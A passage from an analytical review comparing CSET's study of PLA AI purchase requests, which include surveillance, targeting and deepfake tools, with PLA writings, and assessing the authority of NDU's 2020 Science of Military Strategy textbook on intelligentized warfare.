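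In a second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related documents, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. Their definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, specialised chips and autonomous vehicles, so not all of the requests are for AI systems. The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles and satellites for later reports.

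The PLA wanted software for its commanders that would collect news, social media posts and business data and use them to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Other requests concerned the battlefield, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, often by combining data from several kinds of sensor. Many concerned the sea. The PLA asked for AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, improve torpedo homing, and predict the underwater temperatures that affect how sound travels. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests with Chinese concern about American submarines. They are more cautious about space, where the documents were shorter and some terms were ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can mean just an object to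 detect, and "algorithm" might refer to ordinary orbital calculations.

Some requests were for tools of persuasion and deception. One was for a deepfake system that could replace faces in videos, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted to detect deepfakes, analyse people's online activity in order to influence them, and simulate how opinions spread through social networks.

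Many of the purchase requests were for domestic security. One request listed over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Others were for tools to recover deleted data from phones, search payment records for signs of gambling, and score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. CSET could not always tell whether the people under surveillance would be soldiers or civilians.

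The remaining requests included communications for drone swarms, jamming of satellite signals, decoy networks to trap hackers, translation from Ukrainian, and early warning of epidemics. None was for a major weapons system. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests trials and prototypes. Many notices excluded firms less than three years old, yet some called for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. Others called for American-designed chips, a subject CSET returned to in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

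### Requests compared with articles

The requests support the articles on several points. PLA writers had called data the foundation of intelligentized warfare, and the PLA was trying to buy ways to collect and combine it. The engineers in Bresnick's sample had complained about underwater sensors and data links, and both appear among the requests. They had also recommended working with commercial firms, and the public notices were partly meant to attract them. Newspaper writers had predicted that influencing minds would become more important. In this area the PLA sought deepfakes and social media analysis, which are more practical than the brain control discussed in its essays.

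The PLA's purchase requests are a poor match for Chinese scholars' writing on trust in AI. The scholars Bresnick reviewed wanted common standards and much better testing of intelligent weapons. The requests that Probasco and colleagues describe include benchmark datasets for deepfake detection and tools for testing encryption, but nothing for checking whether a decision aid is reliable or can explain its advice. Such work may take place inside military institutes, or requests for it may appear in parts of the collection that CSET has yet to analyse. The units buying AI may also care less about the problem than the scholars writing about it.

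The studies also disagree about whether the PLA sees AI as a way to compensate for weak officers. The PLA accuses some officers of "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy. Probasco and colleagues state that the PLA sees decision aids as one, but they cite other research rather than an example from the requests. Wang and colleagues treat compensating for weak officers as a possible future use. Purchasing records are unlikely to settle the matter, since buyers describe the product they want and seldom give embarrassing reasons for wanting it.

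Requests are also skewed towards things a commercial firm could provide, because the PLA published them to find suppliers, often outside the traditional defence industry. They leave out classified projects. CSET did not count them by technique or military task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. It also does not break them down by issuing unit, so the study does not show whether NDU was buying anything. Other researchers cannot easily check the examples, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds the references, though it invites questions about them. The main limitation is that a request shows only what a unit wanted in 2023 or 2024, not whether a company delivered it, whether it worked, or whether soldiers use it now.

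The purchasing records are independent of NDU's publications, but CSET's explanation of them relies partly on NDU's writing. Probasco and colleagues attribute the PLA's demand for data to its doctrine, under which success in any domain depends on "information dominance". The first source they cite for that doctrine is CASI's translation of NDU's 2020 textbook.

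## How much authority the university's 2020 strategy textbook carries

Specialists who have studied NDU's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* disagree about how much authority it carries, though readers who see it cited as a source for PLA doctrine may take it for an official statement. The book's status matters especially for AI, because no other recent PLA strategy textbook has much on the subject.

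### What the textbook says about AI

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* has a short section, about seven pages in CASI's translation, on the "intelligent domain" as a field of military struggle in its own right, like space or cyberspace. Elsewhere it treats intelligentization as a quality that the whole force should acquire, with mechanization as the foundation, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. Mechanization means tanks, ships, aircraft and other engine-driven equipment, so on this view a brigade still needs modern vehicles, and networks to connect them, while it moves towards AI.

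The formula was close to party policy. In late 2020, a few months after NDU published the book, the Chinese leadership called for the "integrated development" of all three. The timing doesn't show whether NDU's authors had influenced the policy or were repeating what they had heard from their superiors.

In his China Brief article, Wuthnow identified passages where the 2020 revision has more on AI than the 2017 edition. The chapter on war planning has a new section on informatized local wars, which describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization". The 2017 navy chapter covered mechanized and informatized systems, and the 2020 version adds a need for "intelligentized equipment". Most of the other service chapters now also list intelligentization as a requirement. A new chapter on joint logistics covers "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities".

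The subject even comes up in a new section on political work, the party's wartime effort to keep up morale, control news and break the enemy's resolve. The textbook says hostile psychological warfare and attempts to encourage defection have grown more intense in "informationized and intelligentized" wars. It recommends that political officers make more use of the social media platforms WeChat and Weibo.

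These passages mostly describe what the services ought to have. For what units were trying to buy, purchasing records are better evidence.

### The 2017 and 2020 texts compared

Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, two CASI analysts, compared the 2017 and 2020 texts in *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details* (2022), which CASI published just before its translation of the book. They found over 1,200 edits, an average of between two and three for each of the 452 pages, although the book's structure had barely changed. The editors evidently revised the text carefully, but the total is weaker evidence of how much their ideas had changed, since an updated unit name and a new argument may each count as one edit.

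Comparing editions shows what the editors removed, which readers cannot learn from the 2020 book alone, in Chinese or in English.

One omission from the 2020 text is the 2017 text's warning against "technology traps" hyped by strong military powers. A technology trap is an impractical or ruinously expensive technology that one country talks up so that its rivals will waste money on it. Some commentators have described the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, as such a trap for the Soviet Union.

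NDU may have stopped suspecting an American trick and come to believe in the new technologies, and the dates give this some support. NDU released its earlier revision in May 2017. That October, at the 19th Party Congress, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization. After that, it would have been awkward for a textbook to hint that the latest military technology might be a foreign ruse.

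But Xi's speech gave the editors a reason to cut the warning whether or not they still believed it. They may also have wanted the space for other material, or preferred not to tell foreign readers what worried them. Choosing between these explanations would require other evidence, such as later articles by the specialists who drafted the chapter. If one of them kept warning about technology traps in a journal after 2020, the cut would look like political caution. It would look more like a change in the official position if the editors had removed similar doubts throughout the book.

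The deletion proves only that by August 2020 NDU's editors no longer wanted this warning in their main strategy textbook. Doubts continued in the wider PLA. The journal articles in CSET's sample, published between 2020 and 2022, are full of complaints about AI's weaknesses.

### The case for a doctrinal turn

Peyton Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration who works on military innovation, makes the strongest claim for the book. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm of future conflict".

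NDU codified intelligentization in its 2020 strategy textbook, if "codifying" an idea means moving it from articles into the standard course. In their postscript, NDU's editors explain that they revised the book partly because war is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. The book, which is for future generals, covers the subject in most of its service chapters. Wuthnow wrote that PLA analysts had studied the technologies involved for many years but had only just begun to cover them in authoritative teaching materials.

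The claim of dominance is much harder to reconcile with the text. On page 185, the textbook says that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent", which still describes the wars as informatized and some of their features as intelligentized. The three-part formula has the same order of priority. The usual Chinese word for its middle term, 主导 (*zhudao*), can mean "dominant" as well as "leading", and the textbook applies it to informatization.

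The textbook's chapter on operational guidance contains a better candidate for a change in doctrine. PLA strategists use the term "basic operational form" for the main features of modern fighting, to which the force may have to adapt. The 2020 textbook states for the first time that this form has changed from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new term means close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive domain" of human thought. AI might help with such coordination, but the term does not include it.

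Official statements from the same period were also cautious. War on the Rocks, an American online journal, reported that China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". By 2021 the *PLA Daily* was using newer wording for the wars the PLA had to win, but no authoritative source confirmed that it had replaced the term "informatized local wars".

The section on political work, which refers to "informationized and intelligentized" wars, gives Mayer a little more support and suggests that the drafters were not perfectly consistent. But the change looks gradual, because the 2017 revision already referred to intelligentization and the 2020 edition expanded those references.

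Mayer's article is also difficult to check. It has no page references to the textbook. Mayer cites "Fravel, 2022" for the claim that NDU's authors present AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, but that source is missing from the reference list. Mayer also claims that the PLA sees artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, as an extension of intelligentization, but cites a Chinese article from 2024, which cannot show what NDU taught in 2020.

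### Teaching material and the unpublished strategy

Wuthnow calls the book "doctrinal teaching materials" and says it is not doctrine "per se". In November 2020, three months after NDU released the textbook, the Central Military Commission issued a trial outline for joint operations, which it has not published. Unlike the textbook, which is used for teaching, the outline is an order that commanders must obey.

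Wuthnow also thinks the authors probably saw classified material, including the military strategic guidelines, and based some of their judgements on it. They were senior enough to have seen it. Besides Xiao Tianliang, the drafting group included Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the university's National Security College. In the postscript, the editors give as one reason for the revision the setting of the "military strategic guidelines for the new era", which the Central Military Commission had adopted in 2019.

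This is reasonable but unproven. The guidelines' existence was publicly known by 2020, because a senior officer of the Joint Staff Department had discussed them in public when the government released its white paper in July 2019. The textbook explains how to formulate such guidelines only in abstract terms. For instance, it covers the balance of forces between the main theatre and other regions without referring specifically to the PLA. Readers therefore cannot tell which sentences draw on secret documents. The remark about intelligentized features might reflect a judgement by the Commission, or only what NDU's professors had read in the *PLA Daily*.

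In December 2015 Kania pointed out that an earlier edition of NDU's textbook, published that April, called for an "authoritative, unified leadership and command organization" for China's cyber forces. Ten days after her article appeared, the PLA created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together many of its cyber and space units. The passage may reflect advance knowledge of the reorganization, but other PLA writers had made similar proposals, so a well-read professor could have written it without seeing any plan.

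Wuthnow concluded that the 2020 revision was "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy. He still recommended it as the standard reference for foreign scholars, since it explains Chinese strategic thinking as PLA officers learn it.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute goes further on its release page and calls the textbook "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy". In the American armed forces, a capstone publication is at the top of official doctrine, so an American officer would probably assume that the PLA gives this book the same rank. The description is fair if it means the book covers the whole of strategy, from theory to the reserve forces, and ranks above NDU's textbook on campaigns. But China's current military strategy is laid down in the guidelines, which NDU does not set.

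### Censorship and foreign readers

Clay and Lee are the most sceptical. They regard the book as a censored and carefully agreed text, written partly for Western readers. They also doubt that anyone can properly assess its influence on Chinese officers. CASI published this warning and the "capstone" description in the same month.

In China Brief's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (2015), Joe McReynolds, an American specialist on Chinese cyber forces, explained why a carefully agreed text is useful to foreign readers. He complained that "charlatans and self-promoters abound" in writing on cyber war, and that PLA officers with grand theories often speak only for themselves. He trusted the AMS strategy textbook more because dozens of senior authors had spent years on it and vetted it heavily.

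Wording that everyone can agree on leaves out their disputes. A tank officer and an AI enthusiast can both accept a formula about foundation, lead and direction, even if they disagree completely about where the money should go.

Censorship does not always remove the interesting parts, either. McReynolds found that AMS's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* acknowledged that China had forces for attacking computer networks, although official PLA publications had repeatedly denied any such activity. The book also said that hackers in civilian ministries worked under the PLA's "authorization". McReynolds suspected that AMS was asserting the military's claim in a struggle with those ministries. A textbook can therefore contain real disclosures that also serve its publisher's interests. NDU has its own interests too, since a new kind of war is a good argument for more officer education.

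Xiao knew something about foreign audiences. The *CV of Xiao Tianliang* records an invited visit to Georgetown University and lectures in Japan, Zambia and Tunisia. NDU's authors almost certainly know that American analysts study each new edition, and may write some passages to deter or reassure them. The whole book is less likely to be a deception, because NDU has used earlier editions in its own courses and would gain little by teaching its students a false strategy.

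The book's writers probably respond to the prospect of foreign readers more by leaving details vague. A new section on maritime operations, for example, discusses seizing control of important sea areas far from China without naming any of them.

The book's place in the curriculum shows that officers are supposed to read it, but not how much it influences them. If a brigade commander later uses one of its phrases about intelligentization, the phrase may have come from the course, a newspaper or a speech by Xi. Exercise reports or student papers might help identify the source, but foreign researchers rarely see them.

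### NDU and AMS as sources

Before NDU's recent editions, American analysts usually relied on AMS texts for strategy. In *China's Incomplete Military Transformation* (2015), as quoted by the website Taiwan in Perspective, a RAND team called the three AMS editions "authoritative representations of PLA thinking on issues of military strategy". The team considered NDU's *Science of Campaigns* the most authoritative public source on the campaign level.

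If NDU has since taken over strategy, as Wuthnow's PLA contacts suggested, its 2020 textbook has some of the authority that RAND attributed to the AMS series. But Wuthnow mentions this change only in a footnote, as a possibility, and adds that it was unclear whether AMS would publish another edition.

Kania judged in 2015 that AMS's 2013 textbook "might be more authoritative" than NDU's new one, because AMS has a more direct role in making strategy. She also noticed that AMS credited its book to a committee, while NDU credited individual chapters to named people. An NDU passage may therefore reflect the views of one or two specialists more than an AMS passage would, although the drafting group revised the 2020 text as a whole.

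McReynolds's reasons for trusting the AMS series apply only partly to NDU's textbook. AMS published a new edition roughly every fifteen years, while NDU has revised its textbook far more often. The faster schedule keeps the material on technology current but leaves less time for vetting. For a study of AI, up-to-date material probably matters more, since the 2013 AMS edition, though more authoritative, barely discusses the subject.

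The China analyst Peter Mattis gives little credit to analysts who rank *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels, above the *Science of Military Strategy*. By the same reasoning, NDU's textbook deserves more weight than Chen Hanghui's article on the battlefield singularity, even though the article is more exciting. This reasoning doesn't help in choosing between the two institutions' books titled *Science of Military Strategy*.

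Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote a history of Chinese military strategy, treats a change in the guidelines as a change in strategy. The guidelines are unpublished, so he uses textbooks and other writing to work out what they contain. He avoids popular commentary, such as articles in the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, unless a noted PLA expert or active-duty officer wrote it.

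The textbook's claims about AI can be checked against statements from the party leadership and the Central Military Commission. The claim that intelligentization is the PLA's direction is well supported, because the leadership endorsed the same programme in late 2020. The section on the intelligent domain is harder to confirm, because the PLA has never released official guidance on intelligentized warfare.
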